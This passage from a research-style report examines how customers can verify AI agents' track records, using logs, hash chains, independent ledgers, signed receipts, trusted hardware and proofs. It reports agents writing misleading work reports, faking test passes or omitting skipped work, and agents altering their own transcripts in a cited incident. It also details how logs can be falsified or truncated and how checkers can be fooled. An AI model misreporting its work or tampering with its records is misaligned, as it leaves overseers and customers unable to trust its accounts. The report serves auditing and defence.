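Perhaps none of these rules needs to be compulsory. In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published an argument that implies this. Suppose operators' success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Operators can publish their rate or stay silent, but they can't falsify it, and customers know that every operator has one. If everyone stays silent, customers assume the average, 0.5, so any operator above 0.5 gains by publishing. The average among the silent operators then falls to 0.25, so those above 0.25 gain by publishing too. This repeats until customers treat silence as a sign of the worst possible record and practically everyone publishes.

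Ronald Dye showed in 1985 that the argument breaks down if some operators have no record and customers can't tell which ones. Suppose half of them have none and can't prove it. Let *t* be the rate below which an operator with a record prefers silence. Two groups are then silent. Half of all operators have no record, and their expected rate is 0.5. A further share of 0.5*t* have a record below *t*, and their average is *t*/2. Customers who see only silence should expect the average of the two groups:

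(0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5*t* × *t*/2) / (0.5 + 0.5*t*) = (1 + *t*²) / (2 + 2*t*).

An operator whose rate is exactly *t* does equally well by publishing and by staying silent, so this expression must equal *t*. Multiplying out gives 1 + *t*² = 2*t* + 2*t*², or

*t*² + 2*t* − 1 = 0, so *t* = √2 − 1 ≈ 0.414.

Every operator with a record below 0.414 therefore stays silent, and customers treat it as if its success rate were 0.414. An operator that succeeds 10% of the time gains a good deal from this. Operators with no record are rated too low, because customers assume 0.414 when their true average is 0.5. About 29% of the silent operators are hiding a poor record, but a customer can't tell which.

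If the share without a record is *q* instead of one half, the same calculation gives *t* = √*q*/(1 + √*q*). Reducing that share to 10% lowers the threshold only to 0.24. Even at 1%, the worst operators, those below 0.09, still stay silent, because the small doubt about whether they have a record is enough to protect them.

Operators of agents can easily create such doubts. Transcripts are often deleted by default, as Claude Code's are, so almost any operator can plausibly say "we don't have those figures." A legal duty to keep records would make that answer less believable. Zhao and colleagues report that the EU's AI Act will require high-risk AI systems to allow automatic logging, from December 2027 for some uses and August 2028 for others. They point out that the Act doesn't specify which records would settle a particular claim, and many agents won't count as high-risk. Even so, a company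 widely known to be required to keep logs would find it harder to hide a bad record by claiming to have none.

Both arguments also assume that an operator has a single figure and either publishes it or withholds it, but the operator in the 200-task example can choose among 60%, 80% and 90%. Customers could again infer something from an operator's silence only if they knew that a record exists and what a complete one contains. A common format for track records would help, because customers would then notice a missing line as easily as a missing report.

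### What developers ask of their models

Operators usually publish the track record, but it may be based on work reports that the model writes. Two leading developers have published standards for how their models should behave, and both standards cover these reports.

The current version of OpenAI's Model Spec, dated 29 October 2026, organizes its guidance around five values, according to OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. One is honesty and transparency, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes as being truthful about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about. An agent that claims to have read 200 files after opening 50 falls short of that.

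A new section on human oversight goes further. Under it, models should make errors and risks visible and not evade monitoring or correction, according to Cornelißen (2026) in *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern*. By that standard, an agent that doesn't mention the 150 files it skipped would probably also fall short. This matters because omissions made up about a third of the misleading reports in the file reviews by Smyth and colleagues.

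In the January 2026 version of its constitution for Claude models, Anthropic also asks Claude not to create false impressions through technically true statements or selective framing, which would rule out quoting 36 out of 40 as a success rate. Anthropic wants Claude to work as a conscientious professional would, which includes being honest about what it did and didn't do, how confident it is, and what mistakes it made. Claude may decline part of a task, but it shouldn't deliver a weaker result while pretending otherwise.

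These are aims, so they aren't evidence about any particular report. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec*, which predates the October revision, calls the Spec partly a target. Cornelißen quotes OpenAI's acknowledgement that its deployed models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec". In the file reviews, both Claude and GPT models fell short of these aims, misleading the reader in most of the reviews they left incomplete.

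The standards are also written for the model rather than the operator. If an operator collects 200 honest work reports and advertises the best 40, the model hasn't done anything wrong. The model's own honesty is at issue only if the operator asks it to write the advertisement.

### The 200 tasks, stated fairly

To write a fair version of the 200-task record, we need some details that the example has so far left open. Suppose the tasks were bug fixes, and that the operator replaced the model after the first 120 of them. The operator could then publish this:

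> Between 1 March and 31 May 2026, customers assigned our agent 200 bug fixes. It completed 120 correctly (60%, 95% interval 53% to 67%), finished 30 incorrectly and abandoned 50. We gave it one attempt at each task, counted abandoned tasks as failures and excluded nothing. We replaced the model on 20 April. The old version completed 66 of 120 tasks correctly (55%), and the current version has completed 54 of 80 (67.5%, 95% interval 57% to 78%). The count of 200 comes from our customers' ticket system, which neither we nor the agent can edit, and an outside tester confirmed all 120 completions. Our log wrongly listed one test as run. We have corrected that entry, and the error doesn't affect these figures.

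The interval for the whole record comes from the usual approximation, 1.96 × √(0.6 × 0.4/200), or about 7 percentage points either way. It accounts for chance if each task is like an independent draw from the same pool of tasks. Bugs in the same program tend to be similarly difficult, which would make the true uncertainty larger. The interval also doesn't account for the possibility that next month's tasks will be harder.

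A buyer will mostly care about the current version, so 67.5% is the more relevant figure, but it rests on only 80 tasks. The new model's lead of 12.5 points over the old one has a margin of error of about 14 points, so the improvement could still be luck. An operator can give both figures in two sentences. Publishing only the 67.5% would mean relying on the smaller sample when it happened to look better, and the 60% alone would partly describe a model that has been replaced.

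The statement discloses the false log entry, even though it doesn't change the success rate, because a reader who found it later would reasonably wonder about the other entries. If the error had affected the success rate, under the GIPS approach the operator would correct the figure and send it to current customers and to prospective customers who had seen the old one. The operator can still mention the stretch of 36 successes in 40 tasks, as long as it labels that stretch as the best one and gives the full count beside it.

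Few advertisements have room for a paragraph this long, but a single line could read "120 of 200 bug fixes completed, March–May 2026, abandoned tasks counted as failures", with a link to the rest. That is longer than "90% of tasks completed", but a customer with the ticket system's records can check it.

### An agent that can't see its history

Customers may ask the agent how often it succeeds. If it has no memory of earlier sessions, it can truthfully say something like, "I can't see my earlier runs, so I don't know my success rate. The operator may have logs. I can tell you what I did in this session and which parts I checked." Its developer's benchmark score can be useful too, provided the agent explains that the score comes from the developer's test of the model and not from its own work for this operator.

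If the agent has its own notes, it should say who wrote them and what they might leave out. An agent whose notes list 34 completed tasks and no failures could report those counts and add that it can't tell whether it recorded every task. It should not claim a 100% success rate, because it may have run out of time on some tasks before it could write anything down.

An agent with access to a log can give a proper figure, but only for the period the log covers. For example, it could say, "The harness's log goes back 30 days and shows 41 runs. Of those, 25 passed the test program, 9 failed and 7 have no result. I can't see anything earlier." A customer can work out from this that the success rate is between 61% and 78% by the test program's standard.

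The operator may also have put a figure in the system prompt, such as a 98% success rate, and told the agent to quote it. The agent can't confirm the figure from inside the conversation, but it can attribute the figure to the operator and add that it hasn't seen the runs behind it.

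## What can a log prove, and what can it miss?

An agent that counts 41 runs in its harness's log can report that count honestly and still be wrong about how many took place. Someone may have changed the log after the harness wrote it, or the harness may never have logged some runs. A log has integrity if nobody has changed its entries since the harness wrote them, and completeness if it records everything that happened.

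Cryptography protects a log's integrity well and with little computation, but it does little to ensure that the log is complete, and it can't make a false entry true. Even if the operator in the 200-task example sealed its log with the best tools available, the log would still list a passed test that never ran.

### How a hash chain exposes changes

A hash function turns a text of any length into a short fingerprint called a hash. SHA-256, a common hash function, always produces a 256-bit hash. Changing one character of the text gives a completely different hash, and finding a second text with the same hash is meant to be infeasible. Someone who has kept only the hash of a document can therefore check later whether the document has changed.

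In a hash chain, every log entry includes the hash of the entry before it. Here is a short log of one run:

1. The run starts.
2. The agent edits a file.
3. The test program reports two failures.
4. The agent edits another file.
5. The agent reports success.

Suppose the operator edits entry 3 to report no failures. Entry 4 still includes the hash of the old entry 3, so anyone who recalculates entry 3's hash will find a mismatch. The operator can put the new hash into entry 4, but this changes entry 4's own hash, which no longer matches the one in entry 5. Once the operator also updates entry 5, the whole chain is consistent again. A computer can do all of this in a fraction of a second.

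Cutting off the end of the log is easier still. If the operator deletes entries 4 and 5, the first three still form a valid chain, and nothing in them shows that more followed. A change to entry 5 also goes unnoticed, because no later entry includes its hash. In *Agent Flight Recorder*, Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026) edited and deleted events at ten positions in a log of 10,000. The chain exposed the change at every position except the last.

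To sign a log digitally, the operator uses a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can then confirm that the holder of the secret key signed exactly that text. This prevents outsiders from forging the operator's log, but an operator who holds the secret key can still rebuild the chain and sign it again.

A checkpoint held by another party solves this problem. For example, right after entry 5, the operator could give a customer that entry's hash. Because of the chain, this hash depends on all five entries, so the customer can later detect a change to any of them.

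| What the operator does | Chain alone | Chain and a customer's checkpoint after entry 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Changes entry 3 only | Exposed | Exposed |
| Changes entry 5 | Unnoticed | Exposed |
| Deletes entries 4 and 5 | Unnoticed | Exposed |
| Changes entry 3 and rebuilds the rest | Unnoticed | Exposed |
| Never records an event at all | Unnoticed | Unnoticed |

A checkpoint protects only the entries before it, so the operator can still rewrite anything added since the last one. More frequent checkpoints leave fewer entries exposed to tampering. The operator can also delay a checkpoint to alter entries first, so someone has to notice when one is late.

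*Auditable Agents* grades log integrity on a four-step scale: no protection, append-only, hash-chained and signed. A log could reach the top step even if the operator held the only key and no outsider had a checkpoint, so buyers should ask who holds the checkpoints as well as whether the log is signed.

### Merkle trees and public checkpoints

To check a plain chain against a checkpoint, an auditor needs every entry the checkpoint covers, and some of them may be confidential. A Merkle tree lets the operator prove that one entry is in the log without showing the others. Software hashes each entry, then joins the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, repeating the pairing and hashing until one hash, the root, remains.

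In a log of eight entries, for example, the operator can prove that the third is included by supplying three hashes: the hash of the fourth entry, the combined hash of the first two, and the combined hash of the last four. The auditor uses them to recalculate the root and checks that it matches the checkpoint. The proof needs only seven hashes for 100 entries and 20 for a million.

Bindschaedler's system builds a tree for every 100 entries and links each tree to the one before. If *M*ₜ is the root of the current tree and *H* the hash function, the system calculates

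*R*ₜ = *H*(*M*ₜ ‖ *R*ₜ₋₁),

where ‖ means joining two texts end to end. It then publishes *R*ₜ on a blockchain, a public ledger that many computers maintain together. If the operator deletes a whole group of entries, the next published value won't match what is left.

Publishing the checkpoint also makes it possible to catch an operator who keeps two versions of a log and shows one to investors and the other to an auditor. Each version is a valid chain, so neither reader will find a fault in the one they see. In tests by Bindschaedler and colleagues, the setup with published checkpoints detected such a split at all ten positions tried, and no setup without them detected any.

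Instead of putting a checkpoint on a blockchain, the operator could send the hash to a timestamping service, which signs it together with the time, or enter it in a public append-only log. Bindschaedler and colleagues think that these options may be cheaper and simpler when the parties have already agreed on someone to trust, and that a blockchain is worth using when they haven't. They compared the options on paper but built only the blockchain version.

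### The same valid log from two different histories

Checkpoints can't help with the last row of the table. Zhao and colleagues show this with another email from their example of the firm whose agent needs approval to send attachments. The agent's log is signed and hash-chained, and it passes every check. It lists three emails with attachments sent outside the firm, but the mail gateway delivered four from the agent's account.

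They then prove that no rule for reading such a log can avoid the problem. The same month could have two possible histories. In one, the agent sends two emails, both with permission. In the other, it also sends a third without permission and leaves it out of its log. The two logs are identical, so a rule based only on the log must return the same verdict for both. "Supported" would be wrong for the second history and "contradicted" would be wrong for the first, so a rule that never gives a false verdict must return "undecidable". Signatures, chains and checkpoints don't help, because the third email never entered the log they protect.

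The proof assumes only limited dishonesty, since in Zhao's model the agent and the team running it may leave actions out but never invent any. The result also implies that claims of good conduct are harder to support than to refute. One proven violation contradicts the firm's claim, but to support the claim, the firm needs an independent record that would have shown any unauthorized email, such as the log of a gateway that all mail must pass through.

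The same reasoning applies to success rates. In the 200-task example, a log that never recorded the 50 abandoned runs would pass every check, so a customer with only the log couldn't tell whether the success rate was 80% or 60%.

Financial auditing standards distinguish between whether recorded transactions occurred and whether all transactions were recorded. To test the second, auditors start from outside sources, such as bank confirmations, and trace them into the company's books. There is usually no comparable outside source for checking whether an agent's log is complete.

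Even an independent record doesn't always show who took an action. The gateway in Zhao's example recorded which account sent the fourth email, but a person could have used the same account. Until another record shows who sent it, that email remains undecidable too.

### What harnesses record in practice

In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) asked whether someone who wasn't present during a run can check the record the harness leaves. They first examined the source code of sixteen agent frameworks, including OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI. None kept a record that an outsider could check without trusting the software that wrote it. Three kept an append-only log, but the software wrote it itself, and the other thirteen kept no such log.

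A language model made these judgements and had to quote a file and line for each. A model from another company reached the same judgement on fifteen of the sixteen, and it also found no record that an outsider could check. People reviewed the judgements in some other parts of the audit, but not in this one. The sample also excludes Claude Code, because its source isn't public.

The researchers then tested a hash chain against a harness that writes false records from the start. They modified aider, an open-source coding tool, so that in 14 runs it left the model's reply out of its record. In another 14, it added a statement that the model never made, claiming to have rerun the whole test suite with every test passing. The harness's own hash chain verified on all 28 runs, because a hash chain can only show that a record hasn't changed since the harness wrote it.

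Records also lose content without anyone tampering with them. SWE-agent, a widely used research harness, accepts one tool call at a time. If the model sends three in one reply, the harness rejects the reply and sends back a request for a single call. It saves neither message, so the record still looks complete. With GPT-5.5 as the model, 37 of 412 tool calls were missing from the saved records, affecting 19 of 28 runs.

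Such losses were uncommon in the other harnesses. Dai's team compared 365 unaltered records with an independent one and found 33 that would mislead a reader, 31 of them from SWE-agent. Most harness logs may well be accurate, but a reader who has only the log can't tell whether that log is accurate.

### Can a careful reader spot a false record?

Dai and colleagues tested whether a good enough reader could notice that something is wrong. They ran five coding harnesses on fourteen tasks, twice each, with Claude Sonnet 5 as the model. Eight tasks came from real software failures, which the researchers rebuilt with synthetic data, and six came from SWE-bench Verified. Three models then read the 140 records. They also saw the output of the failing test before the run and the final changes to the code, both of which came from outside the harness.

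Given the records, Sonnet 5 correctly named the original software fault in 91% of runs, DeepSeek V4 Pro in 81% and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 74%. None exceeded 17% when given only the final code.

The models were worse at judging their own evidence. The researchers asked them to quote the passages they relied on and to label each one as corroborated or as resting on the agent's word alone. A program then checked who had written each passage, counting even tool output saved by the harness as corroboration. Even by that generous standard, Sonnet 5 overstated the corroborated share of its evidence by 18 percentage points, DeepSeek by 46 and Gemini by 55. Between 4% and 15% of the quoted passages, depending on the model, weren't in the material.

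To test whether readers notice tampering, the team made one change to each of 115 records. They removed a message or tool result, added one that never happened, or altered one, for example by turning a failed test into a passed one. The changes were subtle enough that models shown the original and altered copies side by side did only slightly better than the 50% expected from guessing. One model picked the altered copy 57.5% of the time, and a model from another company picked it 60.9% of the time.

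Each reader then saw single records and had to say whether someone had altered them.

| Reader | Altered records flagged | Unaltered records flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 49% | 5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 49% | 20% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85% | 42% |
| People, majority of three | 37% | 10% |

Gemini caught the most changes, largely because it flagged so many records, including unaltered ones. If one record in ten had been altered, about half of Sonnet's flags would be correct, compared with 18% of Gemini's. Larger changes weren't easier to find. Sonnet caught between 44% and 53% of changes in each quarter, from the smallest changes to the largest.

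Omissions were especially hard to detect. When the researchers asked whether a record was faithful, Sonnet rejected 7 of the 14 aider records with a missing reply, but also 5 of 13 honest ones. DeepSeek rejected 8 of the 14 records with a missing reply and 11 of 14 honest ones, so it rejected honest records at a higher rate.

When asked whether the 14 records were faithful, Sonnet recognized the invented statement about passing tests in all of them. When asked only what had happened, it quoted that statement as the agent's own report in all 14. A manager who asks a model to summarize a log may therefore receive a false claim that the same model would have questioned if asked to look for problems.

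### A second record of the same run

Zhao's argument implies that a better reader can't solve this problem but another record might. A harness has to send requests to the model and act on files and programs, whatever it writes in its own log. Dai's team recorded both kinds of event from outside the harness. All traffic with the model had to pass through a proxy, which logged every request and reply. Other software logged every program that started and every file that changed. The team calls this arrangement a second writer and its log a ledger. They hash-chained the ledger and had a public service timestamp its latest entry.

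A program then compares the ledger with the harness's record. Anything that appears only in the ledger was omitted from the record, and anything that appears only in the record was invented or altered. Most of the comparison is exact text matching, which needs a short set of rules for each record format and exemptions for text that a harness legitimately writes itself, such as an error message.

The comparison found the false record in all 28 of the modified aider runs. The later tests were closer to an auditor's situation.

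| Records tested | Alterations found | Unaltered records flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Runs with Sonnet 5, originals available for comparison | 98 of 115 | Not measurable |
| Runs with DeepSeek V4 Pro, one record at a time | 109 of 115 | 1 of 115, or 37 of 115 with the first exemptions |
| Runs with GPT-5.5, rules fixed beforehand | 64 of 66 | 0 of 84 |
| The same test on two more harnesses, added later | 52 of 56 | 0 of 56 |

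In the DeepSeek test, the comparison flagged 37 of the 115 unaltered records when it used only the three exemptions the team had named before it read the records. An auditor using those rules would have accused many honest operators. Most of the false alarms occurred because, when a run ends with a tool call, the harness saves the tool's output but never sends it back to the model, so the output isn't in the logged traffic. The team had already exempted this for one format and extended the exemption to two others after seeing the results.

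For the GPT-5.5 runs, the researchers published the rules and exemptions before the first run, so they couldn't adjust them to the results. The comparison found 64 of the 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on the 84 unaltered records. It reported missing tool calls in 15 of those unaltered records, but SWE-agent had really dropped those calls. The program also flagged all 199 unaltered records that the team deliberately compared with the ledger of a different task, so the lack of false alarms wasn't due to lax rules.

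The figure for the two harnesses added later is a little less certain. The team's registered scoring script couldn't read one harness's database format and found only 3 of 8 omissions. After the team decoded the format, the same check found all 8. With the registered script, the total would have been 47 of 56.

These results are much better than any reader's, and the exact comparison seems to be the reason. When the models were given the ledger along with the record, they named the fault no more often than before. But the researchers didn't ask them to look for alterations, so that test is incomplete.

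All the runs were coding tasks that lasted at most seven minutes. Matching records could be harder for an agent that works for days or hands parts of its job to other agents.

### What the second record can't show

The ledger checks the harness more than the agent. In the aider test, the comparison caught the false statement about tests because the model never wrote it. If the model had written it, the record and the logged traffic would both contain the statement and would agree. A reader would then have to check whether the test program was in the list of programs that ran. An operator who logs only model traffic would therefore miss this common kind of false report.

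A harness could also give the model false results. The researchers built one that changed a failing test result into a passing one before it reached the model or the record, so the logged traffic contained the same false result. But the other half of the ledger included the exit code, a number that indicates whether a program succeeded. The exit code revealed the change in all 11 runs where the harness had a failing result to change, with no false alarms in 14 honest runs.

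More material can even mislead a reader. In two of the 11 runs, the software was still broken at the end. Sonnet reported this correctly when it had only the record, but said the fault was fixed when it also had the ledger, which contained a copy of the false result. Two runs are too few to estimate how often this would happen.

The exemption for a run's final tool output leaves another gap. In the test of 66 alterations, the comparison missed only one rewrite, which changed "FAILED" to "PASSED" in that output. This matters for track records because a run's last output is often its test result. The exit code would reveal the change, but the ledger doesn't hold the output's text. The comparison also ignores prompts written by a harness, so someone who knew the rules could hide made-up content there.

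To test the program against an informed cheat, the team gave DeepSeek V4 Pro the rules, the exemptions and the ledger entries. In each of two rounds, the model added one false passage to each of 50 records. All 65 attempts with newly written text failed. The other 35 copied a genuine sentence to a place where it didn't belong, and all of them passed the original program because it checked only whether the ledger contained the sentence. After the first round, the team changed one line of the program so that most genuine passages could match only once. The revised program caught all 50 attempts in the second round, but it also flagged 2 of 21 unaltered records from one harness.

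All of this depends on preventing the party being examined from tampering with the log. In the 84 GPT-5.5 runs, the harness could add entries only under its own name and could reach the outside only through the proxy. Agents also have a motive to interfere with records. In a July 2026 incident at OpenAI, some agents altered parts of their own transcripts, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026).

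The operator poses a harder problem, because it usually runs the machine that stores the ledger and could rewrite both records to match. The model's provider also stores the calls it receives, and the operator can't alter those copies. Dai's team retrieved the provider's copies of all 708 calls from the GPT-5.5 runs. Every copy was identical to the one in the ledger, and the comparison produced the same findings with either set.

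This safeguard is useful but limited. The team tested a single provider and fetched the copies within 24 hours. For the two harnesses added later, which receive the model's replies as a stream, the provider returned copies of only about three-quarters of the calls. The copies also cover only model traffic, so an operator could still falsify the list of programs that ran. Where no outside copy exists, a matching ledger shows only that the operator's two records agree.

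### What laws and standards require

Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to "technically allow for the automatic recording ..." throughout their lifetime. It doesn't require hash chains or any other technical protection against tampering, as Bindschaedler and colleagues note. A company could probably comply with a log that only its own software writes, the kind that exposed none of the 28 falsified aider runs.

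The requirement isn't yet in force for most of these systems, because the EU postponed it in July 2026. National Law Review reports that the date moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, including those used in hiring, education, credit decisions and law enforcement. The requirement applies from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already fall under EU safety law, such as medical devices and machinery.

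Standards could fill in what the law leaves open. ISO/IEC 24970, an international standard for AI system logging, reached the final-draft voting stage on 28 August 2026 and was still there in mid-September. A European logging standard, prEN 18229-1, was also awaiting approval that month. Zhao and colleagues had access to neither text, so it is unclear whether either will require a record kept by someone other than the operator.

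A draft from the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops technical standards for the internet, covers how agents identify themselves and get permission to act. It requires tamper-evident audit records. These records must include the action an agent requested, but they don't have to include details such as the recipient of an email. A log could therefore meet the minimum requirements without showing whether the agent wrote to the right person.

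Zhao and colleagues recommend that future guidance require every deployment to name an independent writer for each important kind of action, and to routinely compare that writer's record with the agent's log. For an agent that fixes bugs, the independent writer could be the customer's ticket system. Requiring this comparison seems a better use of regulators' effort than requiring stronger signatures.

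### Cost and privacy

Overhead is a weak reason not to keep good logs. Bindschaedler's system takes about 0.048 milliseconds to record a typical event, while a call to a model often takes seconds. The version in *Auditable Agents*, which also checks each action before it runs, adds a median of 8.3 milliseconds, and Dai's proxy adds about one. The proxy's ledger needs slightly more storage than the records it checks. In the form the team used, it needs 2.8 times as much, because some harnesses rewrite their whole record at every step.

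If each run in the 200-task example has 60 events, the log would take up about 6 megabytes at Bindschaedler's 512 bytes per event, though real tool output could make it much larger. Publishing a checkpoint after every 100 events would take 120 transactions. At the prices the researchers assume, these would cost a total of 28 cents on one of the cheaper networks built on top of the Ethereum blockchain, or about $830 on Ethereum itself. Most of the expense is in setting up the independent record, writing rules for each harness's format, and paying someone to investigate the mismatches.

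Privacy is a more serious objection. A complete log of an office agent's work could contain every customer record the agent opened and every email it drafted. This second copy of the data gives thieves another target, and sending it to an outside auditor exposes the data to more people.

Bindschaedler's system reduces this risk by publishing only hashes and encrypting each event's content with a separate key. If an auditor is investigating three events out of a thousand, the operator can hand over three keys and keep the rest secret. But the system derives the keys for each group of events from a single group key, so a court that obtained the group key could read the whole group. Tool names and times also stay unencrypted, which may reveal a lot about a business.

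Data-protection law can also require a company to erase someone's personal information, but an append-only log is designed so that nobody can remove anything. A common compromise is to destroy the entry's encryption key and leave the unreadable entry in place. In this system, deleting the key for one event isn't enough, because anyone with the group key could derive it again. The operator would have to destroy the group key and protect the remaining events in some other way. Bindschaedler and colleagues don't claim that this would satisfy the law. Auditors could still confirm that the erased event took place, but not what it was.

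How much an operator has to keep depends on what it wants to prove. Zhao and colleagues advise storing only the fields needed to reach a verdict and limiting who can read them and for how long. To prove a success rate, the operator needs only each task's identifier, start time, agent version and result. Outsiders could check these without seeing customers' emails. Checking whether an agent's account of one run is true takes far more data, since the comparison in *Hearsay* matches the full text exchanged between the model and the harness.

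## How can outsiders confirm results and count the runs left out?

An operator that keeps good logs still decides who sees them. A customer who wants outside confirmation can ask for an attestation, a signed statement by another party or device that something happened. Attestations can show that a result is real, but not how many worse results the operator left out. To find that number, someone has to count the runs when they start.

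### Receipts for tool calls

A receipt is a short signed record of one tool call. *Verifiability-First Agents* (Gupta, 2025) gives it six fields: an identifier, the tool's name, a hash of what the agent sent, a hash of what came back, the time, and a signature. The hashes keep the contents private. *Epistemic Guard* (2026) adds two fields, whether the call ran and whether it succeeded, so a reader can tell a test program that ran and failed from one that never started.

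What a receipt proves depends on who holds the signing key. In *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (Basu, 2026), the software that runs the agent signs the receipts and then compares them with the agent's message. The model doesn't have the key, so it can't forge a receipt for a call that never happened. In a test with 1,200 planted errors, the system caught 94.2% of invented tool calls, 87.6% of wrong counts, and an average of 87% across six kinds of error. It wrongly flagged 4% of error-free messages and added less than 15 milliseconds per message. However, planted errors may be easier to catch than natural ones.

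These receipts protect an operator from its agent, but not a customer from the operator. Basu's method uses the same secret key to sign and check receipts, so anyone who can check one can also forge one.

In *Notarized Agents*, Figuera (2026) gives the signing key to the service that the agent calls. If the agent makes a payment, for example, the payment service signs a receipt that records the type of action, the time, whether the request succeeded, failed or was refused, and hashes of the input and output. The service encrypts the receipt so that only the agent's owner can read it, then publishes it in a public log. On a laptop, creating a receipt took 0.45 milliseconds and checking one took 0.28 milliseconds, not counting the time to send it to a real log.

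The main obstacle is that services have little reason to issue receipts, and Figuera puts adoption in 2026 at zero. The owner also has to trust the service, which could sign a false receipt, and the log, which could hold twenty receipts and return only ten, all of which would pass every check. To catch missing receipts, the owner could download the whole log or have services send receipts to several logs, but an agent that calls no participating service leaves no receipts.

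### Statements from test services and brokers

*Governing Actions, Not Agents* (Salfeld-Nebgen, 2026) describes an agent that needs permission to release new software. A central system first issues a random identifier for that release. A test service then returns a signed statement containing its own name, the identifier, an expiry time and the results. The agent can't reuse a statement from an earlier release, because the identifier wouldn't match. The example doesn't include a hash of the tested code. A track record would need one to rule out a genuine result for the wrong version.

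The signature only shows who made the statement, so the customer still has to trust the test service to be competent and independent. The system is a proof of concept with no published measurements of its overhead. Salfeld-Nebgen expects the delay and engineering work to be worthwhile for high-stakes actions but perhaps not for routine ones.

The broker or exchange that holds a trading agent's account is the natural source for confirming its results. An account statement can show what the account earned after actual fees, as long as it lists deposits and withdrawals, since a deposit raises the balance just as a profit does.

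But a statement covers only one account. An operator could open two accounts and have one agent bet that a share will rise and another bet that it will fall. Before costs, one account gains what the other loses. Whichever way the price moves, the operator can show a customer a genuine statement from the profitable account.

### Hardware that attests to the code

Some processors have a protected area, called a trusted execution environment, that is meant to stop even the machine's owner from reading or changing what runs inside. When a program loads, the hardware calculates its hash. It can then sign the hash and the program's output together with a key that never leaves the hardware. A customer who has the source code can compute the expected hash and check that the two match.

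*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) used this to certify test scores. The developer loads an encrypted model, the tester loads encrypted questions and test code, and the hardware signs a statement that ties the hashes of all three to the score. Neither side has to show the other what it loaded. The prototype ran a small Llama model without a graphics processor, and the protection made each word of output 2.2 times as expensive.

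Newer hardware has reduced that slowdown. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) measured a 4% to 8% loss of speed on Nvidia's H100 graphics processors. Asad and Grunseid, who both work at Confidential.ai, reported in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) that the loss on the later B200 was 1% to 3% with careful configuration and 30% to 40% with standard software.

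Protecting a live agent takes more time and money than these figures suggest. In *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026) ran an agent in Amazon's secure hardware to prove that each answer had gone through a public safety filter. The agent and the filter took 25% to 38% longer, and each attestation added about a tenth of a second. The machine cost $0.192 an hour instead of $0.0104, mainly because the protected area needs a lot of memory.

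The customer has to trust the maker of the hardware and whoever can physically reach it. In October 2025, researchers from Purdue University and the Georgia Institute of Technology disclosed an attack called TEE.fail. SecurityWeek reports that an attacker can extract the keys that sign attestations by putting a device between the processor and its memory. Intel and AMD exclude such physical attacks from the protection they offer, according to the forum post *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*. An operator that owns its server has the access and a motive to carry out such an attack, so an attestation from a large cloud provider's machine is probably safer.

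Even sound hardware runs whatever code it receives. As *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026) puts it, "attestation proves code identity, not benignity". If a program deletes failed runs before it calculates a success rate, the hardware will still sign the result. A customer could find the deletion in published source code, but many operators keep their code secret. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) suggests that a language model inside the protected area could inspect secret code and publish a verdict tied to the code's hash. The customer would then rely on that model's judgement.

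### Proofs about hidden data

A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement about data is true without revealing the data. The operator in the 200-task example could publish a hash of its list of results, then prove that 120 of the 200 entries are successes. Customers could check the 60% success rate without seeing one another's tasks.

The amount of computation a proof requires depends on what the operator wants to prove. Proving that a language model ran correctly requires a lot, and Basu cites a system that takes minutes per query. In *NanoZK* (2026), just checking the proof for a small 12-layer model took 41 seconds, or 4 seconds on 12 threads. *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (2025) extends the technique to DeepSeek-V3, a much larger model, but still calls it computationally intensive.

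Proving a success rate should take far less computation than proving a model's calculations, because it only requires counting entries. For some measures, *ZK-SR117* (2026), a design for checking banks' lending models, has the bank prove a summary statistic from totals it has committed to, instead of proving the model's calculation for every borrower.

A proof lets a customer accept the arithmetic with very little trust, but it doesn't show that the data is correct. *Towards Private On-Chain Algorithmic Trading* (2021) notes that a proof can show that a trading program's decision follows from certain prices even if those prices are wrong. The operator would therefore need figures that a broker or tester had signed.

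In *Revisiting Ensemble Methods for Stock Trading and Crypto Trading Tasks* (2025), the organizers of a trading contest propose that developers prove their backtests to investment funds without revealing their strategies, which would protect good strategies from copying. But the proof would be equally valid whether a strategy was named in advance or picked as the best of Gencay's 102 trials.

All these confirmations leave the operator with something to choose:

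| Confirmation | Whom the customer must trust | What the operator can still choose |
|---|---|---|
| Receipt signed by the operator's software | The operator | Which calls to record and show |
| Receipt signed by the service called | The service and the public log | Which agent's receipts to show |
| Statement from a broker or test service | The broker or test service | Which account or test to show |
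| Attestation from secure hardware | The manufacturer and whoever has access to the machine | Which program and data to run, and which results to show |
| Zero-knowledge proof | Whoever supplied the data | Which data to commit to |

### Sealing a forecast before the outcome

An agent that predicts share prices can at least prove that it didn't write its forecast after the price moved. The operator publishes a hash of the forecast today and the text tomorrow, and anyone can check that the two match. The text should include a long random number, because otherwise readers could hash "rise" and "fall" themselves and see which one matches. The same method works for trading orders, although it doesn't show that anyone would have filled the order at that price.

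However, an operator can seal many forecasts and reveal only one. Suppose it runs 64 agents that each guess at random whether a share will rise or fall, six times in a row. Each agent has a 1 in 64 chance of getting all six right, so the operator can expect one perfect record on average and has a 63.5% chance of at least one.

Instead of guessing, the operator can guarantee a correct forecast. Six answers have only 64 possible sequences, so if it seals a different one for each of 64 agents, one must be right. Publishing 64 hashes would cost about 15 cents at the prices Bindschaedler and colleagues assume for the cheaper blockchain network. If the operator uses a separate account for each hash, a customer who sees the correct forecast cannot connect it with the other 63.

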